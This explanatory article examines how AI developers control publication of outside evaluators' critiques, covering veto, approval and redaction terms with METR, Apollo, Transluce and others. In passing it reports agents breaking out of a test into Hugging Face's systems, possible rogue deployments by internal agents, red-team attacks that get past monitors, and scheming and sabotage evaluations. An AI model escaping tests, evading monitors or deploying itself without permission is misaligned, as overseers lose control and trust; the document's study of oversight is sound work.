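# How AI developers handle commissioned critiques whose conclusions they dislike

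## What a commissioned critique is and where its findings can be lost

Companies that build advanced AI systems often ask outsiders to test those systems or check the companies' safety claims. Government agencies sometimes do the same. A commissioned critique is an outside assessment that a developer or agency invited, paid for or supported with special access. The developer or agency is the commissioner, and the person or organisation that does the assessment is the evaluator. Some assessments produce an adverse finding, which is a conclusion that contradicts or weakens the commissioner's claims or plans.

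In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains that it cannot publish everything behind its safety decisions because some of the material would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It instead shows that material to independent evaluators, who publish their reasoned conclusions. Readers who cannot inspect the evidence depend on those conclusions, and if an adverse one never reaches them, they usually have no other way to learn of it.

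Four evaluators recur in the documented cases. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own and reviews companies' arguments about risk. Apollo Research, based in London, specialises in scheming. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines scheming as AI models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's science and technology department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Department of Commerce. Both institutions began as "AI Safety Institutes", changed their names in 2025, and built up their work by testing models that companies shared voluntarily.

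### What counts as commissioned

Payment is a poor test of whether a critique was commissioned. METR takes no money for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it access and free use of their models. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and no payment depends on the results, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

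Privileged access better distinguishes commissioned critiques from uninvited research. In its public list of evaluations, METR marks GPT-4.5 as a "partnership" and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as having "no company involvement". One evaluator can do both kinds of work on the same model. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, OpenAI said that evaluators may freely publish results from independent tests after a model's release but need OpenAI's approval to publish results from the testing period before release.

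It is hard to decide whether a volunteer tester's critique counts as commissioned. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Nathan Labenz describes how he received an early version of GPT-4 as a customer in August 2022, asked whether there was a safety review he could join, and then tested the model for two months without pay. He volunteered, but his report to OpenAI was a commissioned critique because the company admitted him to its testing group while the public had no access to the model.

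Internal dissent comes from employees, who answer to the company's managers. It is harder to distinguish from a commissioned critique when an employee confides in an evaluator who works in the same building. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo Research may publish what OpenAI's staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Until then the employee's worry is still internal dissent, even though an outsider has heard it, and it becomes a finding of the critique once Apollo has established the fact for itself.

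Legally required audits differ from commissioned critiques because the company has no choice about undergoing them. Assessments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic signed in 2026, are a borderline case because the accord's signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. They are still commissioned critiques, because the pledge is not a law and Anthropic chose its own evaluators.

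### The main kinds

**Tests before release** look for dangerous abilities or tendencies in a model. Before OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, the US institute tested the model's cyber and biological capabilities, while the UK institute also covered chemical risks, autonomy and an early version of the safeguards. METR measured how well the model worked on its own and whether it gamed its tests. Apollo looked for scheming and strategic deception. Such results usually reach the public through the system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, tests and safeguards.

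**Contracted red-teaming** is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail. The system doesn't have to be a model. In March 2026, METR reported on a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

**Reviews of a risk report** assess whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion about how much danger its models pose. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Methodology reviews are similar. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it trained a version for harmful uses to see how dangerous the model could become. Few outsiders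 had the infrastructure to repeat that work, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticise its methods and results instead.

**Embedded assessments** place outsiders inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes people with access comparable to an employee's, who can watch a model develop during training and speak directly to staff.

**Law-firm and ethics reviews** usually examine an organisation's conduct or a product's effects on people, rather than what a model can do. After OpenAI's board dismissed and reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, the company had the law firm WilmerHale investigate and published a summary in March 2024. A law firm works for its client, and legal privilege normally lets the client keep the full report private.

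In **government exercises**, an agency commissions the critique. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for instance, had outside researchers attack several AI systems at a security conference in October 2024. An agency's political superiors may find a result inconvenient, even though the agency has no product to sell.

### From the GPT-4 testers to embedded assessors

The early tests of GPT-4 were confidential. A month after the model's release, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI's red team* (2023) that OpenAI had hired about 50 academics and experts, who worked over six months. One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, had used the model to suggest an entirely new nerve agent. Labenz, describing the same effort, counted about 30 participants, half of them engaged, and said the company gave them little guidance. METR, then a project of the Alignment Research Center,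 published its first account of testing GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023.

Over the next two years, testing before release became routine for some developers. In January 2025 METR argued that such tests cannot manage the risk by themselves, because a model can be dangerous before release, while only its developer is using it. Evaluators began to review developers' reasoning as well as their models. METR reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic in October 2025. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a joint exercise that METR began in February 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models.

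In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. In September, the heads of several leading companies promised outsiders employee-like access. Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started on those terms. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

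OpenAI's version was narrower than what was promised. Transluce stated in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied to critics that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

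### Where a finding can disappear

A finding can be lost at seven stages between the decision to invite an evaluator and any change in what the commissioner does. The earliest losses are the hardest to notice because nobody ever makes the discovery.

*Choice of evaluator.* The surest way for a developer to avoid an adverse finding is to commission no critique. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, Elon Musk's xAI said it had commissioned no outside tests for dangerous capabilities before releasing the model in question. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI said it intended to share its model with independent organisations but preferred not to name them, so readers could not judge their skill or independence. A commissioner may also have a say over individual evaluators. OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member who works on its premises, and may screen them for security, confidentiality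 and conflicts of interest. These are ordinary grounds for screening, but the process still gives OpenAI some influence over who does the evaluation.

*Scope.* An evaluator won't report problems that fall outside what it is allowed to examine. The first phase of METR's alignment assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run, the company's largest so far to use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). METR sets its own priorities within that run, but the assessment doesn't cover misbehaviour that arose only in a different run. A narrow scope is not in itself a sign of evasion, since a small team with a few weeks learns more from studying one question than twenty. But the report needs to state its scope plainly, so that readers don't assume a clean result on one run applies to all of them.

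The simplest form of access an evaluator needs is time. In 2025, METR complained that it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini (TechCrunch, *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*). METR expected that the models would have scored higher with more testing effort. A rushed test errs in the developer's favour, because its results don't distinguish an ability the evaluator had no time to uncover from one the model lacks. Evaluators also need access to employees and their conversations. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of OpenAI's four embedded assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. As a partial remedy, Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

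Findings can be lost between the private draft of a report and the published version. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. The public will therefore not learn of the worst behaviour if it turns up in an unreleased model. An evaluator may also soften a draft unprompted, to keep a good relationship, and outsiders can rarely detect that. METR (2026) gave readers an unusual way to check by publishing both the original and updated versions of its May review of an Anthropic risk report, with an appendix on the differences.

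*Review before publication.* The commissioner reads the text and, depending on the contract, may remove passages or refuse approval. The effect varies widely. Lucas Sato of METR listed the material cut from its 2025 report on GPT-5, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances, and said that none of the cuts affected the conclusions or the tone. By contrast, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR stated its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

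A finding can be lost at release if it comes out late or only in the commissioner's summary. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has the final say over what goes into its system cards, though it shows evaluators the summaries beforehand. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Computer security researchers routinely grant such delays because early publication can help attackers. But a delay also means that the public may not hear of a fault until the company can describe it as solved.

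Findings can also be lost at the response stage, when a commissioner accepts a report politely and changes nothing. Labenz told OpenAI that he supported the launch of GPT-4 but that the company did not have the model "anywhere close to under control". OpenAI thanked him for his feedback but would not discuss whether it had set conditions for the release. It did better with gpt-oss, when it recorded which outside recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others.

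### Why suppressed reports are hard to count

Nobody outside the industry knows how many commissioned critiques exist, so nobody can say what share of the adverse ones reaches the public. In contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, both the terms of the agreement and the results are confidential. METR (2026) explained that only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are working on, and that they refer to it by codename. Such rules guard against leaks that could expose an unreleased product, but outsiders cannot distinguish an assessment that ended without a report from one that never took place.

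The known cases are therefore a skewed sample, limited to critiques that a commissioner allowed to appear, that somebody leaked, or that an evaluator protested about. Labenz's belongs to the last group. OpenAI dropped him from the testing group in late 2022, after learning that he had been talking to people outside the company. He then kept quiet for about a year, partly because he worried about damaging his relationship with OpenAI. He published after Altman's dismissal had made the company's inner workings a news story, and might not have done so otherwise.

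Published reports can make commissioners look more tolerant of criticism than they are, while leaks and protests can make conflict look more common than it is. Comparing companies by their number of adverse findings is even more misleading, because a developer that opens its risk reports to METR several times a year will receive a few critical reviews, while one that invites no evaluators will have none.

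Companies seldom say that they dislike a critique's conclusions, so readers have to infer it from what the companies do, and most of that conduct has an innocent explanation. Apollo's terms allow OpenAI to request the removal of confidential information, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". That is the right principle, but it is hard for a reader to check whether it was followed, because the same paragraph can reveal a trade secret and embarrass the company.

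Comparing how a company handles different reports gives better evidence. If one evaluator writes two reports under the same contract, and the flattering one appears in full within a week while the critical one takes months to appear, confidentiality does not easily explain the difference. A mismatch between the stated reason and the missing text is also evidence, as when a company cites security but the deleted passage contains only the evaluator's judgement. Internal messages would be stronger evidence than either, but they rarely become public. The end of a working relationship soon after a critical report is weaker evidence, because such relationships end for many reasons.

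By this standard the Labenz case is ambiguous. According to Labenz, OpenAI's stated reason was that he had talked to outsiders. That reason would have applied equally to a tester who talked to outsiders but loved the product, and his essay describes no such tester for comparison. Anthropic's redactions of November 2026 look more like an attempt to protect secrets than a reaction to conclusions it disliked. The company said it was removing information that could speed up other AI developers, and it left METR's main conclusions in place, although readers cannot check whether every deleted passage contained such information.

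## Who decides whether a report is published

The agreement that gives an evaluator access usually also settles who controls the report, before either side knows what the testing will find. These terms matter mostly when the findings are unfavorable, because a company has little reason to hold back a report that praises it.

### Five degrees of control

A **veto right** lets the commissioner stop a report from being published. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic held this power over their work. An **approval right** means the evaluator can't publish until the commissioner accepts the text. If the commissioner doesn't respond, an evaluator subject to a veto can publish, but one who needs approval has to keep waiting. A company with an approval right can therefore block a report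 by leaving the draft unanswered.

A narrower **redaction right** lets the commissioner remove specified information, and the evaluator may publish the rest. During a **notice period**, the commissioner can read and comment on a draft, but the evaluator decides how to respond to the comments. Under **free publication**, the evaluator has no obligations to the developer. METR has this freedom when it tests a publicly available model without the developer's help, but evaluators who accept confidential information generally accept some limits on publication.

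Suppose an evaluator stages ten attacks on a company's monitoring system, and the monitor misses six. Under a notice period, the company can argue that two of the attacks were unrealistic, and the evaluator decides whether to change the count. With a redaction right, the company can remove the description of how the six attacks got through, but not the number of misses. With an approval right, it can hold the draft until the evaluator accepts a lower number. With a veto, it can keep the test secret.

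In some arrangements, the developer and the assessor share control over the text. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, much of its evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR signed off on the final text in Anthropic's system card. METR could reject wording it disagreed with, but Anthropic could still influence how its own product was described.

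The grounds on which a company may use a right matter as much as the right's name. A company that may redact only trade secrets cannot remove most findings, but one that may redact anything not already public can remove almost everything an insider has learned, including the result. If the company uses it fully, a redaction right that broad is close to a veto.

The agreements documented since August 2025 fall at several points on the scale:

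| Date | Commissioner and evaluator | Terms of publication | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI and METR, report on GPT-5 | Approval right | OpenAI, Sato |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI with METR, Frontier Risk Report | One week's notice of the public report; each company could redact its own non-public information or leave silently | METR |
| September 2026 | Anthropic and METR, summary on Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic could edit the draft; METR signed off on the final text | METR |
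| 15 October 2026 | Anthropic and METR, embedded assessment | Redaction right, no veto | Anthropic |
| 20 October 2026 | Anthropic and METR, review of the misalignment section of a risk report | Veto right and a right to redact any part, under earlier terms | Jurkovic and colleagues |
| November 2026 | OpenAI and Apollo Research, embedded assessment | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Mowshowitz |
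| November 2026 | OpenAI and Transluce, embedded assessment | Transluce has editorial control; OpenAI may request redactions; no published results on internal-only models | Transluce |
| November 2026 | OpenAI with METR and Goodfire, embedded assessments | Independent publication; OpenAI may redact confidential information and request delays | OpenAI |

### OpenAI's approval of the GPT-5 report

In November 2025, three months after METR's report on GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that it reviews and approves assessors' publications to ensure confidentiality and factual accuracy. It cited the GPT-5 report as an example of work published after such a review.

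The contract excerpts that OpenAI released with this explanation are broader than the stated purpose. One lets an evaluator use its results for non-commercial research and publication if it leaves out OpenAI's confidential information and submits the work "for review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure". The excerpts don't list the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse. If OpenAI rejected an accurate report that contained no confidential information, it would break its own stated principle, but nothing in the excerpts would entitle the evaluator to publish anyway. OpenAI called the excerpts illustrative, so the full contracts may contain limits that outsiders cannot see.

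The confidentiality clauses further strengthen OpenAI's position, because one excerpt makes the evaluator's own results confidential. A less restrictive excerpt, apparently from a different kind of agreement, ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts non-commercial research on the publicly released version of a model.

Under that wording, a researcher who found alarming behaviour before a release could repeat the test afterwards and publish the second result. But if OpenAI had fixed the problem by then, the second test would find nothing. Users would be safer, but the public would not learn how close the faulty version had come to release.

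METR gave OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025. Sato said that the cuts, which included some of the context around that report, had no effect on METR's conclusions. Sato is a good witness to what METR had wanted to publish, but readers cannot compare the interim report with the final one, which would be the most direct way to check whether METR's judgement shifted after OpenAI saw the interim report.

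METR also told readers about the review in a "Note on independence". Without such a note, readers can't tell a report that a company has approved from one that the evaluator published freely. An evaluator bound by the confidentiality clause in OpenAI's excerpts would need OpenAI's permission to describe the conditions of its work.

Sato defended the review as reasonable for a report that was public and "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". That is a fair defence of the review of the GPT-5 report, which gave the public more information than it would otherwise have had, but a poor one for an approval right over assessments meant to hold a company to account. In October 2026, Anthropic cited public accountability as a reason for using independent evaluators, and a company cannot be accountable to a critic whose report it can refuse to approve.

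### The Frontier Risk Report and the silent exit

For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR let Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI decide which of their non-public information it could disclose, but did not give them control over the report. METR could read the raw chains of thought of the companies' internal models, which are the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers. It wrote a private report for each company and, after the companies had decided what it could disclose, wrote the public report.

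METR sent the companies a courtesy draft one week before the planned publication date and made clear that it was not asking for their approval. In response to comments, it made minor edits for accuracy and added some information. METR called the companies' lack of an approval right "a meaningful improvement" on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for review and approval.

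METR concluded in its report that AI agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but that the agents could not have made these deployments highly robust. None of the companies had the right to stop METR from publishing these conclusions. However, the conclusions were about the companies as a group, so each company probably found them easier to accept than a similar verdict on its own models alone.

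A company that feared such a verdict could also leave the pilot without the public being told. It could do this for any reason until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR calls this a silent exit. A company could take part in the tests, read the private report about itself, and withdraw if it disliked the findings. METR could still have published its industry-wide report, but without that company's confidential evidence or any sign that it had taken part.

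A company's silent exit therefore has much the same effect as a veto on findings about that company. It is also harder to detect, because the report still appears on schedule with the remaining participants. METR named four participants in the finished report, and readers cannot tell from that list whether a fifth company started and left. METR acknowledged that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability, and that its wish to keep good relationships with companies influenced the design, including the exit option.

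There is a reasonable case for letting companies leave quietly in a first attempt, but it weakens with repetition. This kind of exercise had no established template, and fewer companies might have joined without a quiet way out. Those that did gave METR more direct access to non-public information than it had in its previous outside evaluations. Once companies know what an assessment involves, a company that leaves after seeing its private report is less likely to be reacting to an unexpected burden and more likely to be reacting to the findings.

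### The terms for embedded assessors

Anthropic gave up its veto over what the METR team that started work inside the company in October 2026 could publish, but kept a right to require narrow redactions. Press accounts of the announcement differed mainly in emphasis. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stressed that the company could not silence the six evaluators. EconoTimes (2026), in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, stressed that Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Both accounts are correct, and which matters more depends on how Anthropic uses its right to require redactions.

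In two assessments of Anthropic that it published on 5 November, METR described the company's right to redact as covering "any non-public information" in the text. Most of what evaluators learn when they work inside a company, on its equipment and with its internal tools, is non-public. Anthropic used the right heavily in one of those assessments. A second term protected the findings by letting METR disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction right and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information.

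Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. The company has named SecureBio, which tests what models know about virology, and the consulting firm Accenture, and in October it was in early discussions with Hugging Face and others. The subject matter may explain part of the difference, since a report on biological weapons can help an attacker in a way that a report on a company's risk arguments cannot. That reason applies less well to evaluators who study internal safeguards or procedures. An adverse finding from one of these other evaluators is less certain to become public than one from METR, and Anthropic's description of an evaluator as independent does not mean that the evaluator has METR's terms.

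OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 also replaced the company's power to approve reports with weaker powers to redact confidential information and request delays. Its embedded assessors otherwise publish independently. The details vary by assessor.

Transluce has editorial control of its report. OpenAI receives the report before release and may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. If Transluce objects, it first raises the disagreement with its contact at OpenAI, and can then go to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that fails, it can raise its concerns with the committee directly. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but the committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation, so the procedure doesn't include an arbiter from outside the organisation.

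The ban on publishing results about internal-only models affects Transluce more than the redaction clause does. Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI has not released, but its editorial control over the public report has no effect there, because the report may not include any results about that model. An agreement can therefore combine a right to redact some findings with what amounts to a veto over others.

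Apollo Research plans two reports, one on whether training encourages models to subvert their developers and one on evaluations, internal use and whether such behaviour would be detectable. The terms that Mowshowitz quotes let Apollo say publicly how redactions affect its conclusions. They also let it disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee told Apollo, and explain how that limits the findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the agreement.

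The right to tell readers that a passage was removed, and how much it mattered, discourages removal, although it does not restore the passage. This is probably the biggest improvement in OpenAI's agreements over the 2025 contract excerpts, in which the terms themselves were confidential.

Goodfire's assessment is a weaker test of publication rights. Its primary audience is OpenAI's researchers, who are to use the findings to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish what it learns as the work progresses. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Such work can be valuable for safety, but nobody outside OpenAI is waiting for a particular verdict, so the absence of one would attract less attention.

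METR's agreement is closer to an ordinary assessment. It covers one study of misaligned behaviour in a large training run and a planned second study of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce's staff were due to start a six-week pilot in early December, and Apollo's pilot lasts four months. The protections in their agreements have not yet been tested by an adverse report.

Less is known about how other commissioners handle publication. Google and Meta accepted METR's terms for the Frontier Risk Report, but that was one joint exercise, and either company might still insist on approving a report about a pre-release test of its own model. No report on dangerous capabilities was commissioned for the xAI model in the Future of Life Institute's survey, so that case doesn't show who would control publication. OpenAI lists its work with the US and UK government institutes separately from its third-party assessments,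 so the clauses in its contract excerpts may not bind the institutes.

### What an unused veto shows

On 20 October 2026, METR published a review under terms that let Anthropic veto it or redact any part of it. Anthropic had announced five days earlier that METR's embedded team would publish its results, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had taken on the review before the announcement, so the older terms applied.

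Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the section of Anthropic's August risk report that covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

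Anthropic made no redactions. The reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication review, although they made minor changes to wording and improved some of the methodology after feedback from the company. Anthropic had the contractual power to suppress a damaging review and did not use it, which is better evidence of tolerance than a general promise to welcome criticism.

How much the case reveals about Anthropic's general conduct depends on what else readers would have known. Suppose a reader thinks a company is equally likely to be one that never vetoes adverse reviews or one that vetoes half of them at random. Seeing one adverse review published should raise the probability that the company never vetoes them from one half to two thirds. A second published review would raise it to four fifths.

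This calculation works only if the reader would have noticed a missing review. If the company commissions its reviews in private, the reader sees only those that are published, and can't distinguish a company that commissioned two adverse reviews and blocked one from a company that commissioned one and published it. Every published report is one the commissioner did not veto, so a statement that the veto went unused is not, by itself, evidence of how often the company uses it.

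Anthropic's case is somewhat better than that, because METR's reviews of its risk reports had become a known series. In May 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's February report on the risk that AI could automate research and development. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. A missing review after that would have attracted attention, particularly in the week when Anthropic was telling the public that METR could publish without a veto. The October publication is therefore less surprising, and it does not show what Anthropic would do with a little-known evaluator whose work nobody expected.

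The veto could also have affected the review before Anthropic saw it. Evaluators who know that a company can block their work may soften their wording or leave out contentious claims. The statement that no conclusions changed during the publication review covers only the period after the draft existed. The wording of the main criticism makes heavy self-censorship unlikely, since a reviewer anxious to avoid a veto would hardly have begun with "far from adequate", but a reader could not spot smaller omissions.

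The reviews were also only partly adverse. Jurkovic and colleagues criticized the quality of Anthropic's evidence but accepted, as their best guess, its conclusion that the risk was low. METR wrote in its May review that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based only on the evidence in the original report, but that later evidence had persuaded it that the risk was very low. It accepted the low-risk conclusion again in its November review of the automated research section.

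In all three reviews, Anthropic could accept the criticism without abandoning its central claim. A harder test would be a review that concluded the risk was high and the company should stop using a model. Such a report could affect sales, regulation and relations with investors, so the company would be much more tempted to veto its publication. Anthropic's conduct in October is a reason to expect better of it than of a company with no record, but it does not establish how Anthropic would act with far more at stake.

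### The argument for developer control

Developers have a serious argument for keeping the final say over what evaluators publish. It runs as follows:

1. Evaluators need access that exposes a company's secrets.
2. Outsiders cannot always judge which details are sensitive.
3. Companies would grant less access if they did not have the final say.
4. Therefore the developer should have the final say over publication.

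The claim about secrets is largely correct. Many risks depend on a company's procedures and monitoring as well as on the model, which is one reason Apollo Research wants evaluators to have access equivalent to an employee's. An evaluator who investigates these risks will see unreleased models, training methods and security weaknesses, so careless publication could do more harm after a deeper assessment.

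Outsiders can also misjudge sensitivity. A competitor might use a figure that looks harmless to an evaluator to work out how much computing power went into a training run, or may uncover a secret by combining two innocent details. METR found in November that some of Anthropic's redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to protect. A company therefore has good reason to read a report before publication.

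But the company's judgement is not fully reliable either, because the company gains from calling an embarrassing detail sensitive. It may also withhold information that others need for safety. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies learn about each other's safety work mainly through public documents, because sharing detailed information privately with competitors is socially and legally difficult. Details of a better way to monitor agents, for example, may be commercially valuable for the same reason that every other developer should have them. If a passage would help competitors, that is a reason for caution, but not always enough reason to leave it out.

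Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, accepts that perfect openness is impossible. Evaluators have limited time and have to work around redactions of intellectual property, and METR did not publish the prompts it used in that investigation. She wants readers to see enough evidence to reach their own view, without having to trust the evaluator's judgement on difficult scientific questions. This would also make it harder for a company to hire an overly friendly evaluator, because other scientists could judge the quality of the investigation. A veto over publication weakens that check, because the company can choose which investigations other scientists see.

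The agreements of 2026 offer some evidence against the prediction that companies will always demand more control over publication in return for more access. METR received more direct access for the Frontier Risk Report than in earlier engagements, even though the companies had no right to approve the public text. Anthropic then gave METR's embedded team employee-like access without a veto over publication. Anthropic did hold a veto over the 20 October review, but those reviewers worked only from the company's internal risk report. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish than the embedded METR team.

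Public pressure may explain some of this evidence, because the agreements with fewer restrictions are mostly later ones and companies were under more pressure after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic also knew METR well by October, and may have trusted it with both access and publication for that reason. A company dealing with an unfamiliar evaluator might still refuse deep access without a veto. In the Frontier Risk Report pilot, the companies gave up approval but kept redactions and the option to leave silently, so the pilot doesn't show what they would have shared without those protections. The evidence refutes the claim that developers will never give deep access without a veto, but some control over publication may still make them more willing to give it.

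Even if all three premises were true, they would justify a right to redact on defined grounds, but not a veto. They concern secrets, and a secret is usually a particular piece of information that the company can remove. It can cut the description of a training method, or the instructions for exploiting a security weakness, and leave in the judgement that the training was risky or the security poor. A veto would also let the company stop a report that contains no secrets.

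The same is true of factual accuracy, OpenAI's other stated reason for approving reports. Companies know their own systems best and will often catch mistakes. They can do so during a notice period, as the participants in the Frontier Risk Report did, and the evaluator can then correct the text. An approval right matters only when the two sides still disagree about the facts. The company would then be deciding a dispute about itself, and it would serve readers better to let the evaluator publish its finding alongside the company's objection.

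A veto is most justified when the conclusion itself must stay secret. For example, an evaluator might discover that an unreleased model can break into a widely used kind of software, and even a one-sentence summary could tell attackers where to look. A short delay is enough if someone can repair the software. But if the danger is lasting, or if the model's existence is confidential, removing a few details may not help.

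A developer can withhold a finding from the public and still share it beyond the managers who might dislike it. Under OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, findings about internal-only models go to the Safety and Security Committee instead of the public.

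## What developers may redact and how readers can tell

Most of the embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI can now publish their conclusions, but the companies can still request or require cuts. Disputes are therefore more about which parts of a report appear than whether it appears. A company can let every conclusion be published but remove so much of the evidence that readers cannot check the conclusions.

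### Grounds for removing a passage

Developers usually justify redactions by citing misuse or commercial harm. These two categories cover several reasons, some much easier to check than others.

Information that helps attackers is the easiest to remove without losing the finding. If an evaluator discovers a prompt that makes a model ignore its safeguards against biological weapons, the developer can redact the prompt as long as readers still learn that the safeguards failed, how often they failed, and how much skill the attack took.

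A trade secret is knowledge that is valuable because competitors lack it, such as a method of filtering training data. An evaluator who reads a redacted passage can check whether it contains one. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which concerns Claude Opus 4.6, describes such a check. Anthropic had removed four passages to protect intellectual property. METR found that one of them contained none, though it was commercially sensitive.

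Evaluators collect personal data when they interview employees and read internal messages. They can usually remove a name without weakening the evidence. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), an unnamed Anthropic researcher recalls that staff once skipped some experiments because coding an idea took a day or two, but that they now test many more with AI's help. Readers can weigh that remark without knowing who made it. In a small team, however, the details may identify the speaker, and the evaluator then has to remove more than the name.

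No developer gives embarrassment as a reason for a redaction, and Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI rule it out. But embarrassment can still be a motive when a developer gives another reason. A company that honestly cites the risk of an attack may be more worried about looking careless.

Redactions are hardest to judge when the developer's reason is that the passage could speed up rivals. This resembles a trade-secret claim, because the company benefits from keeping the information to itself. But it is also a safety argument, because if publication helps other companies build powerful models sooner, everyone has less time to make those models safe. A company can therefore tell investors that a redaction serves its own interests and tell the public that it is showing restraint, and both may be true.

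Evidence of danger sometimes also reveals a company's competitive advantage. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that AI is speeding up a company's research so much that people may soon lose track of it. The most persuasive evidence would identify which parts of the research have become faster, by how much, and through which uses of AI. A competitor could use the same evidence as a list of things to try. An evaluator can report the results of a biological weapons test without explaining how to make the weapon, but the measured speedup is itself useful to a competitor because it shows that an expensive method works and is worth paying for.

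An evaluator also can't settle the matter just by reading the passage, as it can with a trade secret, because it has to predict what competitors would do with the information. That depends on what they already know. METR has seen non-public material from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so it may sometimes know that one of them already uses a method that another wants to hide. But it could hardly say so without breaking its promises to the company already using the method.

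### How an evaluator can audit redactions

To audit a company's redactions, an evaluator needs the unredacted document. In 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would commit sabotage, meaning actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the original and the redacted draft and asked it to comment publicly on the planned redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged the redactions by four criteria, which METR used again for Opus 4.6 the following March.

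| Criterion | Question | Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Opus 4.6, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did the company remove, and how much? | Relatively small cuts about data filtering, training, differences between model generations and the state of internal research | Five passages, each with a footnote marking the cut |
| Justification | Do the public reasons fit the missing text? | Yes, all of it concerned misuse or commercial sensitivity | Largely, but METR wanted "operational security" added to the label on the one cut made for public safety |
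| Balance | Do the company's legitimate interests outweigh the public's interest in openness? | Yes | Yes, although Anthropic could have published some of one passage at little cost |
| Materiality | Did the evaluator's substantive disagreements depend on the missing text? | Two sets of details mattered to METR's assessment | The missing text had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

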